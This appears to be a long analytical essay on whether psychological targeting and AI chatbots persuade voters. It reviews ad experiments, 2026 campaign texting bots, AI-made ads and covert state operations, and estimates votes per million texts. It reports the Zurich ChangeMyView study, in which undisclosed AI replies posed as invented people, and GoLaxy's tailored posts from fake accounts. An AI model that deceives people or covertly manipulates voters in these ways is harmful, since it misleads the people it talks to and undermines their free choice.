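Simchon and colleagues recount that Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the firm's supposed success at switching voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Much of the data came from a Facebook personality quiz that collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The firm closed in 2018, after several countries opened investigations.

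A British parliamentary committee judged that relentless targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices is more invasive than obviously false information. The committee did not measure whether such targeting had changed any votes.

The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, examined the company's files and finished its investigation in October 2020. It found that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. The firm's models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, some staff also doubted the models and worried about the gap between what the firm told clients and what it could do. The affair is good evidence that a company misused personal data on a huge scale, but it does little to show that personality targeting works.

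### Personality-matched ads on Facebook

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on consumer products, using three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, but it let them select people who had "liked" a particular page. The researchers used a database of Facebook users who had taken a long personality test to find the Likes most typical of each trait. They then inferred each person's personality from a single Like. Liking the television series *Stargate* suggested an introvert, and liking a page called "Making People Laugh" suggested an extravert.

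The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. Some ads suited extraverts and others suited introverts, and both audiences received both kinds. Matched ads produced 151 purchases per million people reached, and mismatched ads produced 98. The odds of buying were 1.54 times as high with a match (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90). Matching made no difference to clicks, which came from 0.33% of people either way. Although matching appeared to raise sales by half, an RL system rewarded for clicks would not have learned from this campaign to match ads to personality.

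A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads to people's openness. People who saw a matched ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. The entire increase came from people low in openness, while those high in openness responded about equally to both ads.

Neither campaign included an untailored ad, so the results could be due to mismatched ads doing worse rather than matched ads doing better. The third campaign compared a tailored ad with the company's standard one. It promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average according to the database. The standard ad promised intense action, and the tailored ad offered a way to relax after a hard day. The tailored ad raised the odds of installing the game by 15%, much less than the 50% increase in purchases that is the upper figure in the paper's summary.

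Even the 15% may not be due to personality. The researchers compared two lines of text, and one may have had more general appeal, since many extraverts also want to relax after a hard day. A further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that general appeal does not explain the whole effect. However, everyone in the audience got the same tailored ad, so the campaign matched its message to the group's average personality rather than to each person's.

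### Whom Facebook showed the ads to

In 2018 the marketing researchers Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook chooses which members of it see the ad, by holding an auction each time someone is about to be shown one. An ad's chance of winning depends on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how that person will respond, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different people. If the matched ads happened to reach people who were already more inclined to buy, sales produced by the delivery system would be wrongly attributed to matching.

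In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that they were very unlikely to explain these results. The design of the first two campaigns partly protects against this problem. If Facebook had found keener shoppers for the introvert ad in both audiences, that ad would have sold more to both, and the analysis would not have counted the difference as an effect of matching. To produce a false matching effect, Facebook would have had to find keener shoppers for each ad in the audience whose personality it matched.

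That could still happen. If a matched ad sells slightly better at first, the delivery system has more buyers to learn from and can look for others like them, so a small true benefit grows into a larger measured one. In the crossword campaign, the ad written for people low in openness reached 18,210 of them, while the other ad reached only 8,926. This gap could be due to a difference in budgets or to a system that favoured the ad with better results. The third campaign had only one audience, so it lacked even the protection of the crossed design.

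Later data from Meta show how common the problem is. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared ads or campaign settings. They checked whether the people who saw each version were alike, using ordinary facts such as age and the 72 numbers Meta uses to summarise a user when it ranks ads. In 22% of these comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

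They also examined 3,204 tests with a control group that saw no ad from the campaign, and only 0.16% of comparisons in these tests crossed the threshold. Facebook runs the same auction for both groups and withholds the ad from the control group at the last moment, so its algorithms choose both groups in the same way. Researchers can therefore use such a test to measure reliably whether a campaign raised sales among the people it reached, though the test by itself cannot show whether a different message would have done better.

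Most of these researchers work for Meta, but they include Gordon, one of the 2018 critics. They regard uneven delivery as intentional, because an advertiser wants to know how an ad will perform once the platform has found an audience for it. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, stress that this makes it harder to learn why an ad worked, since the test mixes the effect of the content with the effect of who saw it. Burtch and colleagues answer that advertisers can greatly reduce the problem by giving each version the same settings. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest standard.

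The same difficulty affects any system that learns to write from a platform's records, as AdLlama did. Matz and colleagues' results are still evidence that matched ads, delivered by Facebook, sold more than mismatched ones, but it is unknown how much of the difference came from the words.

### What campaign contact does to votes

Political scientists have usually tested simpler forms of campaign contact than personality targeting, such as letters, phone calls and door-to-door canvassing. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such field experiments with nine new ones, run with the canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016. The new experiments increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that campaign contact has zero average effect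 on which candidate people choose in a general election. They give the same estimate for television and online ads, based on less evidence.

Kalla and Broockman argue that these effects are weak because by election day most people have already heard what they care to remember, and otherwise decide by the party label on the ballot. As this would predict, campaigns had meaningful effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. The common explanation that the two sides' campaigns cancel each other out cannot account for these results, because the experiments assigned individual voters at random and an opponent would not have known whom to contact in reply.

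Contact many months before a general election often changed people's stated choice, but the effect faded before they voted. The same contact close to election day usually had no effect even at the time. Because chatbots' effects also fade, the advice was to hold the conversations shortly before people vote, but voters may be harder to persuade by then.

The average effect of zero applies to the methods campaigns used up to 2016. Kalla and Broockman say that campaigns might develop more persuasive messages, and recent chatbots have outperformed professional canvassers in text conversations. But the people in those conversations had agreed to take part in a study, and a better message does not solve the problem of voters who have made up their minds or won't reply.

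One of the exceptions resembles a feedback loop. Early in the campaign, Working America ran large experiments in several states, looked for groups of voters who had responded, and then sent its canvassers to those groups. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. The groups stayed persuadable until election day.

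This is a much larger gain than tailoring produced in most of the survey experiments, and it came from voters in a real election. However, the organisation learned whom to talk to and did not have to write a different message for each group. The method found persuadable groups in only some elections, and they were hard to predict beforehand. Since the 49 experiments revealed no type of voter who was reliably easier to persuade, a campaign would have to pay for new experiments each time.

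### Eight months of ads for two million voters

Critics say that field experiments test too small a dose of political messages. The pollster Mark Mellman compared them to giving one group a single potato chip and then checking whether their health had changed. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose. Before the 2020 US presidential election, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million on 536 online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It aimed the ads at people its models rated as persuadable, and kept a random group of voters out of the programme from the start.

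Facebook could match only about 60% of the people on Acronym's list, and those it matched saw the ads an average of 754 times over eight months. The researchers used public voting records to compare turnout between 1.71 million people in the programme and 288,000 who were left out. The estimated effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Dividing by the 60% match rate gives a rough interval of −0.5 to 0.3 percentage points for the people the ads could reach.

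The average may combine two small effects in opposite directions. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant (p = 0.036), though the lower end of its confidence interval is about zero. The difference was larger for early voting, at 1.0 points. The researchers treat that finding as exploratory, and they had already seen some early voting data when they decided to compare people by their support for Trump. If the effect is real, the ads modestly influenced which side's supporters voted.

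Acronym's programme was large, but voters were hearing from many other campaigns. According to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym accounted for 0.68% of the money spent on Facebook ads about federal races between February and election day. The experiment measured the effect of adding one more advertiser to a crowded election, and it could not show whether anyone switched candidates.

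Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, randomised places instead of people because ballots are secret but officials publish results by area. During the 2018 elections in Florida, a Democratic-leaning group showed its Facebook and Instagram ads in randomly chosen ZIP codes. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, and the effects on the results were very small.

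### Six weeks without political ads

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested the effect of removing every campaign's ads at once instead of adding them. With Meta's help, they randomly selected some of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part, and replaced the political ads in their feeds with other ads for the last six weeks before the 2020 election.

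Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, participation or turnout. Opinions of Trump did not change detectably either, and the experiment could rule out an average effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations. Most people had seen ads only from their own party, so the researchers also analysed each party's supporters separately and found no detectable effect on either group. The researchers had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

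This experiment also tested data-driven targeting more directly than any other large study of an election. For one group of Facebook users, the researchers removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters or website visitors. These made up 62% of political ads. Without them, people saw 10 political ads a week instead of 23.

The only apparent effect of removing these ads was a small increase in votes for Trump, which Allcott and colleagues think was probably due to chance. It is plausible that the targeted ads had been helping Biden, because most of the presidential ads were Democratic, but the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. It also came mainly from people who would have seen few political ads anyway, and removing all political ads did not have the same effect. The test could not show whether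 a well-targeted ad works better than a badly targeted one, because it removed the targeting and most of the ads together.

About 46% of the presidential ads that people saw asked for donations, while only 26% aimed to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already decided. The parties used their data largely to find supporters and ask them for money, and personality profiles would do little to help with that.

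An effect too small for this experiment to detect could still be worth paying for. A Cato Institute research brief reports the results as upper limits: $1,000 of ads produced at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, or at most 30 net votes once voters who switched sides are included. Earlier research put television ads at about 6 votes per $1,000. The Facebook ads may therefore have had no effect or been cheaper per vote than television ads, and a sample of tens of thousands was too small to tell which. Lewis and Rao had the same problem with commercial ads.

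### What campaigns gain by testing their own ads

Hewitt and colleagues analysed a survey archive that shows campaigns running the feedback loop manually. The archive covers 146 experiments by 51 campaigns in 2018 and 2020, including the failures, which published collections of experiments often omit. Three of the researchers worked for Swayable, which ran the tests.

Those ads moved stated vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points on average, while the field experiments found effects near zero. The surveys measured opinion immediately, among people paid to watch the ads, whereas in Acronym's programme only 53% of the video ads played for at least two seconds with at least half the picture on screen.

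Testing helps a campaign only if it picks better ads than staff would without it. It probably does, given how poorly rules of thumb predicted the best ads in this archive. An LLM asked to write the most persuasive ad it can would draw on much the same rules, so a campaign would still need to test the result.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections. The arithmetic is simple. In the earlier example, testing ten ads on 10,000 people each found a winner that beat the average ad by 0.24 points. At $2.50 per person, that costs $250,000, however many voters then see the winner:

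cost per extra vote = $250,000 / (0.0024 × number of voters reached)

A campaign that reaches 100,000 voters gains 240 votes at about $1,040 each, while one that reaches 5 million gains 12,000 votes at about $21 each, not counting the cost of showing the ads. These figures assume that the survey effects carry over in full to real voters, but the field experiments give good reason to think they don't. If only a tenth of the effect carries over, each vote costs ten times as much, though the larger campaign still pays less per vote.

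A small campaign could use generative AI to write a thousand versions of an ad cheaply and still be unable to afford the surveys needed to find the best one, because generative AI does not reduce the cost of surveying respondents. The campaign would gain more from a chatbot that got feedback from its ordinary conversations with voters, provided that their replies predicted their votes.

### AI comments on ChangeMyView

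None of these election experiments used messages written by an LLM, but a field experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum did. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling users, and counted how many replies the original posters marked as having changed their view.

The researchers compared three kinds of reply. The model wrote generic replies from the post alone. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had succeeded on the forum.

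In a draft the researchers circulated, personalised replies changed the person's view in 18% of cases, generic replies in 17%, and replies from the specially trained model in 9%. The rate for human commenters was about 3%. The difference of one percentage point between personalised and generic replies measures the effect of tailoring, but news coverage focused on the sixfold advantage over humans. The analysis covered fewer than 500 posts. If these were divided equally among the three types of AI reply, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of personalisation runs from about −7 to +9 percentage points. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit, but it was far too small to rule out a valuable one.

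The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised the three kinds of AI reply, but people chose which posts to answer, and the human average includes hurried one-sentence replies. Some of the AI's replies were also written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. An invented life story can make an argument more convincing, and the results don't separate its effect from that of the argument.

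The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had agreed to take part. An ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to tell participants as much as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university issued a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The draft therefore never went through peer review, and other researchers cannot check its data.

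According to the draft, no user raised the concern that these accounts might be using AI. This is some evidence, from ordinary online life rather than a laboratory, that people do not notice AI persuasion unaided. However, the forum's rules forbid users from accusing one another of using AI, which weakens the evidence because anyone who suspected it had a reason to keep quiet.

ChangeMyView's users had also asked to hear the other side. Voters who haven't asked may be harder to persuade, as the people in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment were.

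## What real campaigns have used, and how many votes it could move

In 2026, US political groups used chatbots to text well over a million voters who, unlike ChangeMyView users, had not asked to hear an argument. Campaigns also used AI to make video ads, and covert operations abroad have used it to write social media posts. The public record shows fairly well what these campaigns sent, but estimating how many votes the messages won also requires experimental results.

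### Chatbots that text voters

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns tried AI text conversations in the midterm congressional elections. Staff give an LLM approved material and instructions on how to approach voters. It can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

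One of the candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't support. He told CBS News that using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and that he saw them as another way to make people feel listened to.

In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a person still writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and that an AI chatbot takes over when someone answers. Convos, which sells such chatbots, advises campaigns to have the bot introduce itself in a sentence and ask a question. The company promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language.

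These systems share some of Clogger's features. An LLM writes the replies and adapts them to what the voter has just said, and campaigns use what voters tell it to shape later messages. But none of the vendors that NPR quotes describes training a chatbot on the results of its conversations. Campaign staff seem to be the ones who learn from the results, much as they do when they test ads in surveys.

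The chatbots' text messages may also persuade less than the long, fact-filled conversations that had large effects in experiments. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost its lead over human debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, and text messages are usually even shorter.

### How many voters answer

One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, citing CBS News).

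An independent case suggests that the first figure is realistic. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided, and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded. Taylor's margin was too large for these conversations to have decided the result.

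Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that a higher share of people respond, 5 to 10%, but this is hard to reconcile with the firm's own totals. He said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The two statements could both be true if the firm texted each person several times, or if many replies were too brief to count as conversations. For a single text to a large list, 1.7% looks plausible and perhaps slightly high.

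Santalucia's figure for people who stay is also 10 to 20%, but he was counting those who exchange ten or more texts. The number of texts is probably a better guide to how much persuasion someone received than whether the conversation lasted an hour, since a text conversation can include long gaps.

Some people in the industry expect far more replies. Andrew Missey, who works on such tools, argues in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that the main benefit of AI is the capacity to respond. He imagines an organisation that texts 100,000 people and receives 20,000 replies. At the Wisconsin rate it would receive about 900, which a modest team of volunteers could handle.

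Telling people they are texting a machine may not put them off. The Wisconsin chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant, and a founder quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* said some people respond more readily and talk longer when they know it is a machine. He called this anecdotal, and he sells the product, but it is consistent with the experiments in which AI labels made little difference to persuasion.

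### $187 million of AI-made ads

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, has the best count of AI-made ads. It includes ads that carried an AI disclaimer, ads identified by news organisations or the tracking firm AdImpact, and ads that the project's own staff flagged and confirmed. By May 2026 the project had found 33 ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed 164. Spending had reached $137 million by mid-October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million.

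The researchers call their list an undercount, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and AI is often hard to spot. On the September list, 69% of the ads did not disclose their use of AI.

The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show the ads, and it would have been the same if a film crew had made them. These sums don't measure spending on personalised persuasion, because many of the ads used AI to put an opponent into a scene that never happened, and an ad like that can go to everyone in a state. Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, as the New York Times reported in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

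Republican groups produced about 90% of the ads, according to Deck. Democrats mostly avoided making such ads and tried to use the Republican ads as evidence that Republicans could not be trusted, according to the Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* warned that such ads might hurt the candidates they were meant to help.

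Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of campaigns and strategists were using AI in their work. The survey appears to be one of 68 campaign professionals by the newsletter Anchor Change, so the 87% would be about 59 people. This more general figure is even weaker evidence about persuasion, because it would include people who only use a chatbot to tidy up press releases.

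### What strategists expect from tailoring

Strategists mostly describe individual tailoring as something still to come. At a Harvard event in September 2026, the Republican consultant Sara Fagen predicted that a campaign would eventually press a button and send 20 million people "20 million different campaigns" (Pazzanese, 2026, *You like Ike*). She thought this probably wouldn't happen by the 2028 presidential election but might by the one after. Doug Sosnik, who has advised many Democrats, expected 2028 to be the first real AI campaign.

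Firms were already selling something closer to mass production. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) describes a Republican firm, Push Digital Group, using AI to create hundreds of versions of an ad automatically, and Democratic companies using it to speed up fundraising emails and donor research. A campaign with hundreds of versions still has to pay for surveys to find out which version works on which voters, unless simulated voters can replace real ones.

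Fagen and Sosnik expect that replacement. They told the Harvard audience that pollsters would build "synthetic" groups of voters to test messages on, especially to stand in for people who are hard to reach by phone. Simulated listeners matched real people on ChangeMyView poorly, which is a reason for caution. Pollsters also have the least data for checking simulations of voters who don't answer the phone.

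Some campaign uses of AI in 2026 may be unreported. Santalucia told NPR that candidates who buy AI texting are reluctant to talk about it, partly to protect a competitive secret and partly because they don't know how the public will react. A campaign that had trained a chatbot on voters' replies would have the same reasons to keep quiet.

### Covert operations by states

A government running a covert operation has fewer scruples than a candidate and doesn't have to win over donors or journalists. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first, from May 2024, described five operations and rated each on the Breakout Scale, which measures, from 1 to 6, how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. As Tadepalli points out, none scored above 2. Many operations got hardly any replies to their posts, so they had ChatGPT write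 some.

This is good evidence that writing had not been holding these operations back, because they still lacked an audience after AI gave them fluent posts in any language. However, OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches using its own models, and a competent government could run an open model on its own computers, where no company would see it. The first report also predates the models that performed best in persuasion experiments. The Breakout Scale measures how widely posts spread, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

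Documents from a Chinese company, GoLaxy, describe something much closer to Clogger. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made them public in August 2025. In the documents, GoLaxy advertises a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles of individuals, and writes posts tailored to them for accounts that pass for real people. The company had gathered files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. The documents describe work aimed at Hong Kong and at Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied running such campaigns.

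If the documents are accurate, they show what the company wanted to sell and what data it held. A file on a member of Congress doesn't show that anyone tried to persuade that person, let alone succeeded. The documents contain no experiment with a control group. GoLaxy's claims are more believable than Cambridge Analytica's because it had far better technology available, but sales documents are weak evidence in both cases.

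### The argument from missing effects

Tadepalli accepts that AI out-persuades experts in experiments, but argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects ought to be visible by now. He cites the reply rates, the failed covert operations and three other observations as evidence that they aren't.

Tadepalli points out that Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and lost badly. He also argues that AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards the side using it, which polls would have partly missed, yet the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Investigators found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China, and Tadepalli, appealing to readers' own experience, doubts that any of them changed anyone's mind.

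His explanation is that experiments are persuasion on "easy mode". Participants have already agreed to give their attention, whereas a canvasser first has to get a voter's attention. Participants also treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, considers the experimental effects real and important but expects several bottlenecks to limit them outside experiments. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Don't Panic Yet*, an earlier review of generative AI in the 2024 elections, reached a similar conclusion. It added that AI-driven microtargeting had shown limited effectiveness and that traditional sources of influence had mattered far more.

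The election result does little to support Tadepalli's stronger claim. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and they might have lost by more. James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026 (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*), but the fakes could still have reduced his margin. Total ad spending in the election passed $7 billion (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*), so the AI ads accounted for less than 3% of it. Even if each dollar spent on them had won twice as many votes as a dollar spent on ordinary ads, the difference would have been small compared with the effects of other causes.

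The ads were also a poor test of the experiments' findings. The largest effects in the experiments came from conversations, and viewers couldn't converse with a video of a candidate standing next to Hillary Clinton. If those videos failed to persuade voters, that is also the usual result for campaign ads in field experiments on general elections.

The polling argument has a similar weakness. AI ads had been running since at least May, so the autumn polls already included any effect they had in the summer. Polls can be wrong for many other reasons. Fagen and Sosnik mentioned the difficulty of reaching younger people and people without degrees by phone, and 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* covers research showing that AI can pass as a human respondent in surveys. We can't tell from a four-point error with so many possible causes whether AI moved the vote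 by a tenth of a point in either direction.

Readers' own experience is the weakest evidence of all, because the bot accounts they notice are the unconvincing ones. In the Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView, the researchers reported that no user had raised a concern about AI. Someone persuaded by an account they took for a person would not remember it as AI persuasion.

The "easy mode" explanation is right about attention but less convincing about trust and weak opinions. Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their views of presidential candidates, a subject on which few Americans are indifferent. The reply rates are better evidence than the election returns because they measure attention directly. They support Simon's claim that AI persuasion is hard to deliver, but they don't show that it fails to persuade the people it reaches.

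### From a million texts to a few dozen votes

*The era of AI persuasion in elections is about to begin* (Tal Feldman and Aneesh Pappu, MIT Technology Review, 2025) estimated that a campaign could generate a personalised conversation for every registered voter in the United States for less than $1 million. That is about 0.6 cents per person, assuming ten brief exchanges with each of 174 million people. The estimate excludes the cost of getting people to respond.

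Suppose a campaign texts a million people a month before an election, 1.7% reply, and 10 to 20% of those who reply stay for a real conversation. Assume the conversation changes the votes of 3.9% of them. That figure is Lin and colleagues' result for likely Trump voters, although they measured opinion on a scale, not votes. Assume also that 40% of the effect remains after a month, in line with the follow-up to conversations with GPT-4o.

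| Step | Assumption | People left (low) | People left (high) | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 | 17,000 | 59 |
| Stay in the conversation | 10–20% | 1,700 | 3,400 | 5–10 |
| Change their vote | 3.9% | 66 | 133 | 26 |
| Still changed on election day | 40% | 27 | 53 | 2.5 |

A million texts produce between 27 and 53 votes. The largest loss is the 983,000 people who ignore the text and never talk to the chatbot. Texting all 174 million registered voters would produce between 4,600 and 9,200 votes, spread across the country.

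Other assumptions change the estimate, but it stays small. If 10% of people replied, the top of Vector Political's range, the campaign would gain 156 to 312 votes. If it held the conversations on the eve of the election, so that none of the effect faded, and everyone who replied was as persuadable as those who stayed, it would gain 663 votes, or fewer than one for every thousand texts. But the 3.9% may be too high for short text messages, and some of the people who reply will already be supporters. A chatbot could still help by getting supporters to vote, but the experiments on petitions and small donations don't show how much it would raise turnout.

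Because the steps multiply, doubling any of them doubles the votes, but some have more room for improvement than others. Personal data made the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments about 5% more persuasive, and the same gain here would add one to three votes. Raising the reply rate from 1.7% to 3.4% would add 27 to 53 votes.

A feedback loop might therefore do more good in the opening text than in the conversation. Fliggy's hotel negotiator owed much of its success to getting more managers to respond, and replies are a far better signal to learn from than votes. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the standard deviation is about 12.9 points, so the number of texts needed to detect a rise to 1.9% is:

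texts per version = 2 × (2.80 × 12.9 / 0.2)² ≈ 65,000

A campaign with a list of a million people could compare 15 openings at once. With a few million more texts, it could probably also learn whether retired people and students respond to different openings. The experiments on tailored messages paid people to read them, so they can't show whether tailoring makes a stranger more likely to answer. As with clicks, the danger is that the text that gets the most replies may be the one that annoys the most people.

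### Effects too small to see

The same arithmetic shows why the absence of visible effects proves so little. Fifty-three votes per million people texted is an effect of 0.0053 percentage points. To detect it in a randomised experiment on everyone who was sent a text, a campaign would need:

people per arm = 2 × (2.80 × 50 / 0.0053)² ≈ 1.4 billion

No election has that many voters, so a programme could work exactly as assumed here and still be undetectable in polls, results or even a perfect experiment of this kind. But an effect that small would matter only in an extraordinarily close race. The midterms make it unlikely that AI persuasion moves elections by many points, though few of the people who ran the experiments predicted that it would.

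Researchers could get around the problem by randomising people after they reply, rather than before they are texted. Each person who replied would be randomly assigned either to the persuasive chatbot or to one that only answers questions about how to vote. If the conversation changes 3.9% of votes among those who reply, about 2,600 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect. At a 1.7% reply rate, a campaign could recruit both groups by texting roughly 300,000 people, about a quarter of the number texted in Wisconsin. It would have to survey the participants afterwards, and it would need more of them if many dropped out of the conversation.

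### Cost per voter

Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to persuade a voter, taking into account the difficulty of reaching people. Simon reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for LLM chatbots, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people with chatbots, or 10,000 with traditional methods.

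That would be a useful but modest saving, and a large campaign might not achieve it. Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional methods are much easier to scale. A campaign can reach more people on television by buying more airtime, but only a limited number of people are willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, and each additional one probably costs more to find than the last.

Texting at the rates seen in 2026 would cost more per vote than their estimate. Assuming each text costs two cents to send, a million texts would cost $20,000. Generating the 17,000 conversations would add about $100 at Feldman and Pappu's price. Dividing the total by 27 to 53 votes gives roughly $380 to $740 per vote. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because this one counts only votes that last until election day. Still, the cost per vote depends almost entirely on the reply rate, and a cheaper or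 better language model would barely change it.

### Rival campaigns and crowded phones

Fung and Lessig expected the rival campaign to buy its own machine. If it does, and both sides text similar numbers of undecided voters with equally good chatbots, one side's 53 votes roughly cancel the other's, and a side that stops texting falls behind. The side with the longer list or the earlier start has the advantage. In 2026 the two parties had not yet reached this balance with ads, which were mostly Republican. Vendors told NPR that Republicans were also adopting AI for texting faster, but Parsi and Defend Our Courts were both using it for the other side.

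Rival campaigns also compete for attention, and each additional campaign makes people less likely to answer any of them. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that she received as many as five political texts a day, that they made her "super, super annoyed", and that she had no idea who was behind them. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI was a poor way to fix a channel that people already hate.

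A chatbot makes this worse by removing the volunteer work needed for each conversation, which used to discourage campaigns from texting more people than their volunteers could answer. If chatbots lead ten campaigns to text the same million people and the reply rate falls to 0.5%, each campaign would gain 8 to 16 votes instead of 27 to 53. Better models can't fix that, and neither can better data about the recipients if every campaign has it.

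### Assistants that voters consult by choice

None of these limits apply to an assistant that people open themselves, because it doesn't have to interrupt them as a campaign does. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). McQue reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for information about the 2026 election, and that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

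Someone who asks an assistant which candidate to support has already replied and is already paying attention. If a million people did so, and the assistant argued for one side as effectively as Lin and colleagues' chatbot, the assumptions used for the texts would give:

1,000,000 × 0.039 × 0.4 = 15,600 votes

That is roughly 300 to 600 times what a million texts produce, even though the model is no more persuasive than before. The best answer to Tadepalli and Simon is that attention is indeed the bottleneck, but there is a product that has people's attention.

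But the 15,600 figure depends on an assistant instructed to win votes for a candidate, and ordinary assistants aren't. In Velez and colleagues' experiments, a slanted chatbot also had more effect when people were discussing the subject it was slanted on than when it slipped arguments into other conversations. An assistant would therefore mostly influence people who ask about politics, many of them in the last days before an election, when there is little time for the effect to fade.

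Campaigns can't instruct these assistants, so they try to change the information the assistants draw on. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers about them. His team worked with a candidate for a transport board in the Denver area, a race chatbots seemed to have no information about. The candidate arranged profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so the site would list the contest.

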